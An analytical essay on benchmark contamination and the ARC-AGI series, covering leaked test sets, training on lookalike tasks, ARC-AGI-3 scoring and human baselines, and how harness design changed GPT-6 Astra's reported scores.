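Larger models that already have some ability can gain from far fewer copies. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which a 7-billion-parameter model trained on three copies of six whole benchmarks and 10,000 clean examples. The model averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, 10.8 points more than when it was trained on 15,000 clean examples instead. Training on 1.2 million clean examples gave a higher average, 61.2%, so one cannot tell from a high score alone whether a model saw the test questions or just had more clean training.

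Opoku and Banahene tested how well rewording questions reveals contamination. They leaked 100 of 200 GSM8K problems to each of four models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, and repeated the training with four random seeds. Compared with the unleaked problems, accuracy on the leaked ones rose by 25 points in the original wording and by 19 points in new wordings the models had never seen. A tester who compared only the two wordings would find a gap of 6 points and miss about 76% of the effect (uncertainty range 50% to 113%).

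This seems to contradict Schaeffer's result, in which rewording removed the whole gain. The results probably differ because Schaeffer's models could solve almost no competition problems without the leak, so they could only rely on the stored text. The models in *CleanScore* could already do some arithmetic and could connect a reworded problem with the one they had seen.

Spiesberger and colleagues also tested questions that had not leaked. They trained Olmo 3 on half of a benchmark, with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, and tested it on both halves. One benchmark they used was MuSR, which tests reasoning about short stories. The table shows their results alongside two from Opoku and Banahene, whose science questions come from ARC-Challenge, a benchmark unrelated to ARC-AGI.

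| Leaked material | Gain on leaked questions | Comparison questions | Gain on those | Visible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 25 points | Reworded | 19 points | 6 points |
| ARC-Challenge, one model | 49 points | Reworded, same answer options | 51 points | −2 points |
| Half of MuSR | about 20 points | The other half | about 20 points | about 0 |
| Half of ZebraLogic | 11.5 points | The other half | 6.5 points | 5 points |
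| Half of MBPP | 17 points | The other half | 9 points | 8 points |

On MuSR, training raised the scores on both halves by 20 points, so a tester who had kept one half completely secret would have found no difference between them. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training items were semantic duplicates of test questions, and training at even that low rate added 10 to 11 points on the unseen part of MuSR.

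Scores on related benchmarks mostly did not rise, which suggests that the models had learned something specific to the test. The evidence for this is weaker, because the related benchmarks were poor comparisons. Olmo 3 scored barely above chance on the benchmark related to MuSR, so its score there might not have risen even if its reasoning had improved somewhat.

### A public and a withheld score for the same system

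ARC-AGI-2 consists of puzzles in which a solver must work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that collects up to 29 candidate answers from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, then has GPT-5.2 compare the reasoning behind them. Land tuned the system on the 120 public evaluation tasks and measured its score on them as 76.11%. ARC Prize then ran it on 120 semi-private tasks, where it scored 72.9%.

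The gap is 3.2 points. With 120 tasks in each set, the margin of sampling error on that difference is about 11 points either way, so the system's advantage on public tasks could be anything from −8 to 14 points. Land suggests that some loss on new tasks is natural, but the two runs also differed in ways that probably lowered the semi-private score. ARC Prize used a mode in which OpenAI does not retain the queries, which prevented the system from testing its code as it wrote it. OpenAI's API was also unstable at the time, and many requests failed.

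Even with that margin, the comparison rules out a system that mostly repeats stored answers to public tasks. A system that had memorised nearly all the public tasks and could solve only 30% of new ones would have scored close to 100% on the public set and about 30% on the other. Land reasonably concluded that he had not overfitted the system to the public set by much.

The comparison cannot rule out training on the format, because both sets have the same format. Suppose training the three underlying models on thousands of similar grid puzzles had raised the system's score from 50% to 75%. The score would have risen on both sets, as it did on both halves of MuSR, and the gap would still be close to zero. Land also reports 94.5% on the semi-private set of the older ARC-AGI-1, whose tasks he had not used to design the system. This is further evidence against overfitting by Land, but it cannot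 show what the developers of the underlying models had trained them on.

A large gap between scores on an old benchmark and a new one is also ambiguous, because the new tasks may be harder. Landgrebe and Smith contrast scores above 70% on SWE-bench Verified with about 23% for comparable models on SWE-Bench Pro when it came out. They take this as evidence of contamination, but acknowledge that the newer benchmark's designers deliberately chose longer and harder tasks. To separate contamination from difficulty, a tester needs people or unexposed models to attempt both sets, as Zhang and colleagues did for GSM1k.

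### Who holds the test

Withholding a test set protects a benchmark only from people who don't have access to the set. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, but Epoch AI did not disclose this until 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of the problems. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned of OpenAI's role only then.

Epoch said that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership earlier, and that it should have negotiated harder for permission to tell the contributors. It confirmed that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. It also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and that Epoch was withholding a separate set, which later contained about 50 problems, to check OpenAI's results independently.

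There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement. But a developer can benefit from a test without training on it, for instance by scoring several versions of a model and releasing the one that does best. The withheld set would reveal only a large advantage, because if a model solves about a quarter of the problems, a comparison of 250 accessible problems with 50 withheld ones has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Epoch also has to send the withheld questions, but not the solutions, to OpenAI's servers when it tests a model hosted there.

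*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, recommends that organisations outside the leading AI companies run evaluations and keep withheld test sets under strict access controls. Zhang and colleagues had to send GSM1k to commercial models through APIs, so they kept a few finished problems in reserve and sent them to no model. If a company trained on the logged queries, its model might later do better on the problems it had received than on the reserved ones, although so few problems could reveal only a very large difference.

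### When familiarity is legitimate

Programmers often flatten nested lists, and no one objects if they do it from memory. A model that has learned such exercises is like Talwar's transit chatbot, which needs fare information because passengers ask for it. On this view, some of what Spiesberger and colleagues count as contamination is legitimate learning.

This defence works when the test contains familiar tasks in about the same proportion as the job does, and when the model can handle the small changes found in real work. A bookkeeper, for example, sees the same kind of invoice every week but with different amounts. Schaeffer's contaminated models would have been useless for that work, since they failed as soon as the numbers changed. The tester can check whether a model handles such changes by giving it new examples of the same routine work.

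The defence is much weaker for a claim of AGI. It fails completely under ARC Prize's definition, which concerns skills the system does not yet have. Under OpenAI's charter, familiarity with routine work counts, but a score on well-practised tasks is weak evidence about jobs nobody prepared the system for. A supporter could reply that developers will eventually prepare a system for every job. Developers would then have to show that they had done so by testing the system on new tasks from each kind of work, since a high score on one familiar benchmark would not be enough.

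## How ARC-AGI tasks became training targets

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI benchmarks with a different rule for every task, so that practice would be of little use. The series began in 2019 and now has three versions. Nobody could memorise the withheld tasks, but developers still found ways to train for them.

### Grids with a hidden rule

ARC-AGI-1 tasks have the same form as the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that Land's system tackled. The solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three, and applies it to a new grid. The rule might be to keep only the largest shape, or to extend every line until it hits a wall. The solver gets two attempts, and the answer must match exactly. The grids have at most 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. People see coloured squares, but a language model usually receives rows of digits, with one digit for each colour.

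*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) states that the tasks assume only what children typically know before age four, such as what an object is and how to count. Two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%.

Memorizing the answer to every published task would not solve the private tasks, because they have different rules. Three examples are also too few for the kind of statistical learning that works on millions of photographs. The ARC Prize Foundation's technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) even claims that no "previously learned heuristics" help with ARC-AGI-1. That was the aim, but the first competition, in 2020, already cast doubt on it. The winner solved about 20% of the private tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written grid operations, which are effectively heuristics.

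### From 20% to above 90%

Progress was slow for the next few years. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the best scores were still around 34% in early 2024, although developers had scaled up base language models (those without a reasoning stage) more than 10,000-fold since 2020. Scores jumped to 53.5% in the 2024 competition through test-time training, in which a system adjusts its weights on each task's example pairs before answering it. *ARC-AGI-2* instead gives the competition's highest score as 55.5% and credits it to a team called MindsAI.

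In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private tasks, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that OpenAI disclosed training this version on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 tasks. OpenAI released a different version of o3 the following April.

A forum post titled *ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated :(* argues that this training turned the benchmark into another test of memorised rules. "Cheated" is too strong, because ARC Prize publishes the training set for systems to learn from, and OpenAI said the tasks were a tiny fraction of o3's training data. But ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3 trained without those 300 tasks, so outsiders could not tell how much they had contributed.

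ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It keeps the grids but requires several steps of reasoning, and people take about 300 seconds per task instead of 30. At launch, ARC Prize (2025) reported 0% for language models without reasoning and single digits for reasoning systems. The best score was about 3% in May. By December, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6%, and *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports that GPT-5.2 had scored 52.9% at $1.90 a task. In 2026 the best scores passed 90%.

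### Training on lookalike tasks

*ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could train for such a benchmark without seeing any of the withheld tasks:

1. Ask a model to write new tasks in the style of the public ones.
2. Have a model solve them, writing out its reasoning.
3. Check the answers automatically and keep the reasoning that led to correct ones.
4. Train the model on that reasoning, and start again with the improved model.

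Answers to these grid tasks are easy to check. If the developer stores each new rule as a short program, running the program gives the correct output, and a computer can compare it with the model's answer cell by cell. No person has to label anything, so the loop can produce millions of tasks.

As a rough illustration of how many rules generated tasks can cover, suppose that every rule is a sequence of operations from a list of 50. There are then 125,000 possible three-step rules and 6.25 million four-step rules. A million random three-step tasks would cover all but about 0.03% of the three-step rules, so a secret three-step task would almost never involve a new rule, even if nobody had leaked it. A million random four-step tasks would cover only about 15% of the four-step rules. Covering longer rules therefore takes more tasks, but a developer can generate them.

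When the training data covers the test tasks well, the model has little left to work out during the test. By Chollet's measure, the same score represents less intelligence because the model learned more of the solution in training.

ARC-AGI-2's design probably made training on imitations of its tasks more effective. According to eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’*, its public, semi-private and private evaluation tasks follow the same distribution, so that testers can compare scores across the sets. Land needed the shared distribution to check that he had not tuned his system to the public tasks. But it also means that what a model learns from imitations of the public tasks will carry over to the secret ones.

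NVARC, a team from NVIDIA, did this openly, as the competition allowed. It won in 2025 with 24.03% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-2, at about $0.20 a task, using a model with only 4 billion parameters. Chollet and colleagues report that the team relied heavily on synthetic data (generated tasks), combined with test-time training. The runner-up, which used a different kind of model, scored 16.53%. The 7.5-point gap doesn't measure the value of the synthetic data, because the two systems differed in other ways too.

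Some very small systems did fairly well on ARC-AGI-1 without training on similar tasks. CompressARC, which has 76,000 parameters, solved 20% of an ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set. It starts from random weights for every puzzle and learns only from that puzzle, so contamination cannot explain its score. CompressARC is clearly not AGI, so a system can get a moderate score on ARC-AGI-1 without general ability, even if it was never trained on similar tasks.

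### The colour code in Gemini's reasoning

In December, ARC Prize (2025) published evidence suggesting that commercial models had learned the ARC-AGI format. While testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it found the line "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid" in the model's reasoning. The prompt contained grids of digits and mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor any colours, but 3 stands for green and 6 for magenta in the benchmark's colour code.

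Luck is an unlikely explanation. If the model had known the ten colours and paired them with the digits at random, it would have had a 1 in 90 chance of getting these two right. The usual numbering of colours in computer terminals doesn't explain the match either, because there 3 is yellow and 6 is cyan. ARC Prize concluded that the underlying model had learned a good deal about ARC-AGI data, and this seems right.

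The model's knowledge of the colour code is much weaker evidence that Google trained it on lookalike tasks. The public tasks have been online since 2019, along with display software that contains the code, so a model trained on much of the web could learn it without anyone targeting the benchmark. If a model would show knowledge of the code 95% of the time when its developer had used lookalike tasks, and 80% of the time when the developer had only collected web pages, someone who thought the two explanations equally likely should raise the probability of lookalike training only from 50% to 54%. These percentages are invented, but any pair in a similar ratio would give a similarly small change.

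ARC Prize believes this kind of overfitting is happening "either incidentally or intentionally, we cannot tell", and Chollet and colleagues add that they cannot quantify how much it helps. ARC Prize published one excerpt from one model, in a post that also promoted its next benchmark, so it had some interest in the conclusion. It also has a reason not to offend the companies, because five leading AI laboratories sponsored the development of ARC-AGI-3, as ARC Prize announced when it set up its verification programme.

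Base language models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, according to *ARC-AGI-3*, although their training data presumably included the public tasks. Reasoning models must therefore have gained something beyond stored answers, which could be a better general ability to reason or practice at reasoning about this kind of puzzle.

Testers could learn a little more by randomly reassigning the digits that represent colours. The rules would stay the same, so a large drop in the score would show that the model depended on the usual assignment. But a steady score would not rule out training on ARC-like tasks, since a developer can shuffle the colours in those tasks too. Only the developer can settle the question, by comparing two versions of the same model, one trained with ARC-like tasks and one without.

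### Withheld games that differ from the public ones

ARC Prize concluded that withheld tasks need to differ in kind from the public ones. ARC-AGI-3, which it released in March 2026, replaces the pairs of grids with 135 turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and a click, and has to discover even the goal. Each game has at least six levels, the first of which serves as a tutorial.

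| Set | Games | Who receives them |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Everyone |
| Semi-private | 55 | Companies whose models ARC Prize tests through an API |
| Private | 55 | A very small number of partners, for the competition |

ARC-AGI-2 had roughly ten public tasks for every private one, whereas most of the ARC-AGI-3 games are private. The private games are also harder, and their mechanics overlap little with those of the public games. These changes make imitating the public games less useful, but testers can no longer take a system's lower score on the private games as a sign of overfitting, because people do worse on them too.

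One kind of preparation that ARC Prize tries to keep out of its official scores is *task-specific overfitting*, in which developers build a system with knowledge of particular games and then test it on those games. ARC Prize demonstrated this with software that scores 100% on the public set by replaying recorded human moves. In a less extreme case, *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) reported in August 2026 that an agent running on GPT-5.6 had won all 183 public levels. Agno, the company behind the agent, explains that the perfect runs were "warm", meaning the agent reused what it had learned in earlier runs on the same games. ARC Prize never puts public-set scores on its official leaderboard.

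*Domain-specific overfitting* is preparation for ARC-AGI-3 games in general. A developer might train a model on thousands of generated lookalike games, or write strategies for such games into the harness. ARC Prize chooses the harness for official tests, so it can exclude a specialised one. It cannot inspect a company's training data, so it promises to discount such training only "to the extent possible".

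The designers also had to make the games different from one another. Their test was whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar. For example, if each separate solution took 400 lines, the pair would fail the test if a joint program took 400 lines or fewer.

This standard is lenient. If two 400-line solutions share 320 lines, a joint program needs 320 + 80 + 80 = 480 lines. That is only 40% shorter than the combined 800, so the pair passes even though the solutions are four-fifths identical. The check is weaker still when the solutions differ in length. A program that solves both games also solves the longer one, so it should need at least about as many lines as that game's own solution, which is always more than half of the total. The check therefore catches little besides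 near-duplicates. It also compares ARC Prize's games only with each other, not with games that a company may have generated for training.

Random play is a smaller worry because the designers accepted a level only if random moves would solve it at most once in 10,000 tries, with some exceptions for tutorials.

### Counting actions

ARC-AGI-3 is scored by Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), which compares the number of actions a system takes on a level, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the level score as

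$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

ARC Prize squares the ratio of human actions to system actions so that blind trial and error scores almost nothing. If the human baseline is 10 actions, a system that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for any length of time between moves without lowering its score.

The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on. For a game with *n* levels, of which the system completes the first *k*,

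$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\, S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

The first term is a cap. A system that completes four levels out of five can score at most 10/15, or 66.7%, however fast it was. The final benchmark score is the average over all games. (The paper sets *n* to 5, but it also requires at least six levels per game, so the 5 must be an example.)

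The paper is inconsistent about the maximum score for a level. Its text gives 115%, but its equation applies the limit of 1.15 before squaring, which allows 132%. ARC Prize's scoring documentation supports the text, stating that a system can receive "at most 1.15" for a level. The difference can affect whether a system gets a perfect score. Suppose a system earns the maximum on the first four levels of a five-level game. If the maximum is 115%, it can use about 20% more actions than the baseline on the last level and still score 100% for the game. If the maximum is 132%, it can use 68% more.

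Under either reading, a perfect score does not require matching human efficiency on every level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* says it does, but the same post explains that the cap was raised above 100% so that one weak level would no longer drag down an otherwise strong run.

The human baseline has also changed. The Decoder reported that at launch it was the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records a switch to the median player on 14 April. ARC Prize's analysis of Astra describes the baseline as the median among players who completed the level, but the scoring rules specify the upper median, which is the third-best of four players. If four people complete a level in 10, 12, 16 and 30 actions, an AI system that needs 16 matches the upper median, whereas the second-best player needed 12.

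| Rule for the baseline | Baseline | The system's level score |
|---|---|---|
| Second-best player | 12 actions | 56% |
| Ordinary median | 14 actions | 77% |
| Upper median | 16 actions | 100% |

ARC Prize estimates that the new baseline and the new cap together raised scores by only half a percentage point. The best models scored about 0.5% at the time, so the estimate is a poor guide to how much the changes would raise a score near the top of the scale.

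On the hardest levels, the baseline can depend on very few people. Only 2 of the 14 people who played the public game bp35 finished its ninth and last level, which accounts for a fifth of the game's score. Because the baseline is the upper median, the slower of those two players sets it for that level.

### Why the average person scores 48%

ARC Prize wrote in *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published four months later, OpenAI estimated from the official gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48%.

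The 100% means only that at least two people finished each game. ARC Prize's table of results for the 25 public games lists 342 attempts, and in 145 of them (42%) the player finished the whole game. The other players earned partial credit at best. Many people who do finish a level are slower than the baseline, because the baseline is their median. An average of about 48% is therefore plausible.

The forum user momom2 calls the contrast between 100% for people and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize arranged its measurements to get the result it wanted. The accusation goes too far, because ARC Prize published its rule for including games, but the rule is weak. About ten people tried each of 414 candidate games, and ARC Prize considered a game for inclusion if at least two of them finished it. A game that only one person in five can finish would meet that condition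 62% of the time, and a game that only one in ten can finish would meet it 26% of the time.

The 48% is also an imperfect measure of human ability. Testers had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each game they finished, so they could earn more by abandoning a hard game and trying the next one. The median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes of the about 20 allowed. More determined players would probably have scored higher. The same people would probably have scored below 48% on the withheld games, which are harder. ARC Prize has published no average human score for those games, so nobody can say exactly how far Astra's near-perfect score on them exceeds an ordinary person's.

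### Whether the 2026 models had practised

No developer appears to have said publicly whether it trained its 2026 models on games like those in ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's post about GPT-5.6 Sol's scores and ARC Prize's analysis of Astra leave the question open.

Some evidence suggests that earlier models had not practised on the public games, or had gained little from it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Both models repeatedly mistook the games for old video games such as Tetris, Sokoban and Pong, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. GPT-5.5 took ls20, one of the public games, for Breakout, although a model that had practised on those games should have recognised it.

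This leaves the question open for models released later in the year. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports Chollet's view that any rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI, but that follows only if the rise comes from general ability. Training on similar tasks would also raise scores rapidly. Such training remains possible with games because each game contains a win condition, so software can check whether a model has succeeded without an answer key.

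Lukas Donkers, who designed some of the games, said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that training on the 25 public games probably would not help much with the others, because the games are too dissimilar. He may well be right about those 25, but his argument doesn't cover a company that generates thousands of varied games to train on. That company would first have to invent the games, and *ARC-AGI-3* reports that finding ideas was often the hardest part of making the benchmark's games.

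The semi-private games themselves could also have leaked. Before Astra's test, ARC Prize had sent them to OpenAI's servers to test GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. But a log of a game reveals less than a log of a written question, because it contains only the levels the model reached. Logs from models that scored below 1% would have contained little of the later levels, which count most toward the score.

ARC Prize could read Gemini's remark about green and magenta, but it could not see the reasoning that Astra carried from turn to turn in its best run, which scored 99.9%, so a similar clue is harder to find there. It could read the notes Astra wrote under the other harness, which contain a compact algebraic shorthand for objects, positions and plans. ARC Prize describes this shorthand as improvised, but a model could also have developed it by practising on many similar games, and the notes alone are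 not enough to tell which happened.

### The next version

ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years before o3's result, ARC-AGI-2 about a year, and ARC-AGI-3 a little over five months. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), a summary of an interview with ARC Prize's co-founder Mike Knoop, mentions plans to release a new version each year, up to a fifth. After Astra's result, ARC Prize named no successor and gave no date. It said only that it was considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

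In December 2024, Chollet proposed that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This criterion does not depend on any single version of ARC-AGI. A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not meet it, because ARC Prize may still be able to build another such benchmark, as it did in 2025 and 2026. A failed attempt to build one would be hard to interpret, since the designers might have run out of ideas. The evidence would be stronger if many independent teams tried and all failed.

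## The same model under different harnesses

GPT-6 Astra's best scores on ARC-AGI-3 are 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. The model and the 55 semi-private games were the same in both cases, so the gap comes from the harness, not from training or the choice of tasks. The harness passes each frame of the game to the model and determines what the model can remember between moves.

### What a model remembers between moves

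ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)* describes the Standard harness as taking one action per reply, so it may call the model hundreds of times in a long game. At launch, the prompt told the model that it was playing a game, that it should win, and that its entire reply would carry over to the next turn. The prompt did not suggest using the reply for notes, but ARC Prize later reworded it to do so, as announced in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

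Reasoning models do most of their thinking in private messages that they write before the visible reply. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the harness discarded these messages after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol still had its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so about 42 frames fit within that limit at one character per cell. One of Astra's games ran past frame 700. Under these rules, an early discovery stays in the conversation only if the model keeps copying it into new replies.

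*Retained reasoning* keeps the private messages in the conversation, so the model can continue a plan it has already made. *Compaction* summarises a conversation that has grown too long instead of cutting off the beginning. OpenAI uses both in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool. ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness lets a model use its own developer's versions of such features.

With both settings on, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. It completed all six levels of a game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI was testing its own model, five days after Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had taken the record, so it had an interest in a higher score. But the games and settings are public, so anyone willing to pay for the runs can check the result.

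### Claude Opus 4.6 with the Duke harness

Researchers at Duke University had already found a much larger effect on a single game. Their harness lets a model write and run Python code to search its own history of frames and moves. They developed it on three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, before they had access to the rest. On a variant of another game, tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On bp35, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

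*ARC-AGI-3* seems right to conclude that the format of the frames did not hold the model back, since the same model could nearly master a game in that format. The paper also concludes that success with such harnesses on seen games does not carry over to unseen ones, and The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* accordingly describes the 97.1% as a score on a known environment. However, tr87 is not among the three games that the paper says the researchers had. If they had not seen it, the 97.1% shows successful transfer to a new game.

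The two results show that the same harness can be decisive in one game and useless in another. This may be because a better record of past moves helps a model only if it can work out the rules from that record.

### Astra's twelve runs

ARC Prize ran Astra on the semi-private games under both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before replying.

| Reasoning effort | Score: Standard | Score: Provider Adapter | Cost: Standard | Cost: Provider Adapter |
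|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

On the Standard harness, the score depends heavily on effort and differs by 45 points between low and max. On the Provider Adapter, all six scores are within 3.2 points of each other, and the lowest is 34 points above the best Standard score.

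The bottom row is the most surprising. If "none" switches private reasoning off completely, the Provider Adapter had no private reasoning to preserve in that run, so the rise from 35.2% to 96.7% must come from how it manages the rest of the conversation. Oddly, Astra also did twice as well on the Standard harness with no reasoning as with low effort. Perhaps without private reasoning the model writes more of its reasoning in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. ARC Prize does not say whether this happened.

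The Provider Adapter runs were also cheaper at every effort level. On games that Astra solved under both harnesses at the same effort level, the Provider Adapter runs were about 3.66 times faster and used 49% fewer tokens, the units of text that models read and write.

Astra scored 98.6% in its max-effort run on the Provider Adapter. It used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has inferred the rules of a game, it generally uses about as few actions as a person. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from machines even after machines could finish the games.

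The 99.9% run cost about $342 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. ARC Prize also says the electricity to run a human brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent. Its definition of AGI requires learning "as efficiently as a human can", and Astra meets that standard on these games if efficiency is measured in actions, but not if it is measured in dollars.

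### Supplying knowledge or restoring memory

A harness can raise a score by giving the model information about the task or by letting it keep what it has found out itself. Only the second is compatible with a claim about the model's own ability to learn. Chollet made a similar distinction in his July reply to OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepted general API settings if they are available to every customer and weren't designed with the benchmark in mind.

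ARC Prize's software that replays human moves consists entirely of task knowledge. Retained reasoning and compaction are at the other extreme, because they contain nothing about grids, keys or levels and are equally useful for repairing a program. The Duke harness is harder to classify because searching one's own history is a general ability, but the researchers chose that tool after studying three of the games, and *ARC-AGI-3* counts even the choice of tools as human help.

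A tester can check the classification by experiment. If a harness only restores memory, it should improve performance on most long tasks, including ones its designers never considered. If it supplies knowledge of the benchmark, the gains should appear only on games like the ones the designers had seen. Astra's gain on withheld games suggests that the harness restores memory. A stronger check would be to compare the same two settings on long tasks unrelated to games.

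Some results cannot be classified. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Claude Opus 5, whose official ARC-AGI-3 score was 30.2%, completed all the levels when it ran in a harness that Nvidia had built. The article does not describe what the harness contains. If it is general, a model released six weeks before Astra could already finish the games, and Astra's main improvement was needing less help. If Nvidia wrote strategies for the games into it, the result is better evidence of its engineers' ability than of the model's.

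### A shared interface or the product as sold

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness on two grounds. First, every model gets the same minimal interface, so differences in score reflect differences between models rather than between their developers' software. Second, the interface provides everything needed to solve each game but leaves the model to decide what to write down. ARC Prize expects a future AGI to manage the games with this little help.

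OpenAI replies that no test measures a model in isolation. It trains its models to keep their private reasoning, and customers use them that way, so a harness that deletes the reasoning tests them in a form customers don't use. OpenAI also found the low scores hard to reconcile with Sol's other results. Sol had finished *Pokémon FireRed* and beaten a randomised daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which was released after the model's knowledge cutoff.

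A shared interface can still favor one model over another. When the harness deletes retained reasoning, a model trained to rely on it loses more performance than one trained to think in its visible replies. The Decoder also reports a complaint that ARC Prize may have tested Sol through an older kind of API that lacked features Anthropic's API already had. If so, even July's official comparison, 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5, was made under unequal conditions.

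OpenAI has the better case about what to test for AGI. Its charter refers to "highly autonomous systems", and ARC Prize's definition also refers to what a system can do. Neither requires the memory to be inside the model's weights. An employer who uses the system gets its memory too. A person who forgot every thought after each move would probably also do badly at these games, but that wouldn't show that the person lacked general intelligence. Since a generally capable system might well fail on the Standard harness, a low score there is only weak evidence against AGI.

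But this weak evidence is still relevant, because someone who can acquire any human skill should be able to learn to write notes that a reader without their memories can use. Nurses take over a ward from the previous shift's notes, and engineers maintain code whose writers left years ago. Astra's score of 62.7% suggests that it does this well but unreliably, which would matter in any job that passes work from one session or worker to the next.

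OpenAI's approach also makes the result harder to check. ARC Prize could read what Astra carried forward on the Standard harness, in notes such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", but not on the Provider Adapter. Testers therefore know least about how Astra solved the games in the Provider Adapter run, which supports the strongest claim.

### What the human testers could use

ARC Prize says in its testing policy that it tries to replicate the same procedure for every test-taker, human or AI, when scoring, but neither harness does so exactly.

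| Test-taker | Remembers its own earlier thoughts | Can keep written notes | Can run code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human tester | Yes | No | No |
| Astra, Standard harness | Only what it wrote in its replies | Yes | No |
| Astra, Provider Adapter | Yes, partly in summarised form | Yes | No |

The Provider Adapter is closer to the human conditions, because people remember what they were thinking a minute ago. For comparing Astra with people, 99.9% is therefore a better figure than 62.7%. It still somewhat favours Astra, which could reread exact coordinates from earlier frames, whereas a person had to remember a picture. People also played against the clock, so they had reason to try moves quickly, while Astra could deliberate before every move. On the other hand, people saw coloured shapes moving on a screen, which probably made objects easier to notice than they were in a list of 4,096 symbols.

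Letting the model run code makes the comparison with the human baseline much less fair. ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, an outside team's harness that gives the model a sandbox for running programs. In tu93, a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict patrols, and checked their predictions against what happened in the game. A person with a laptop and the skill to write such programs might also have beaten the human baseline. ARC Prize therefore treats the PRO-LONG results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

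No human score is comparable with the Standard score. ARC Prize could get one by having people play in a relay, each making a single move after reading recent frames and the notes of earlier players. Astra's 62.7% would look poor if such teams scored 95% and impressive if they scored 40%.

### From "no harness" to two scores

In March 2026 ARC Prize announced that its official leaderboard would not use a harness, arguing that future AGI systems would not need "task-specific external handholding". It moved harness-based results to a separate community leaderboard and warned against reading them as progress towards AGI. Calling the official setup harness-free was misleading, because a fixed prompt and rules about what to carry forward are already a harness. *ARC-AGI-3* expected the best general ideas from external harnesses to move into the models' own APIs. It cited the precedent of step-by-step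 reasoning, which began as a prompting technique and was later built into OpenAI's o1.

In July, Chollet replied to OpenAI that developers could use their own settings if ARC Prize reported the settings and the cost clearly, though he conceded that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue". On 3 September, ARC Prize published Astra's scores under both harnesses and said it would continue to report both, with labels.

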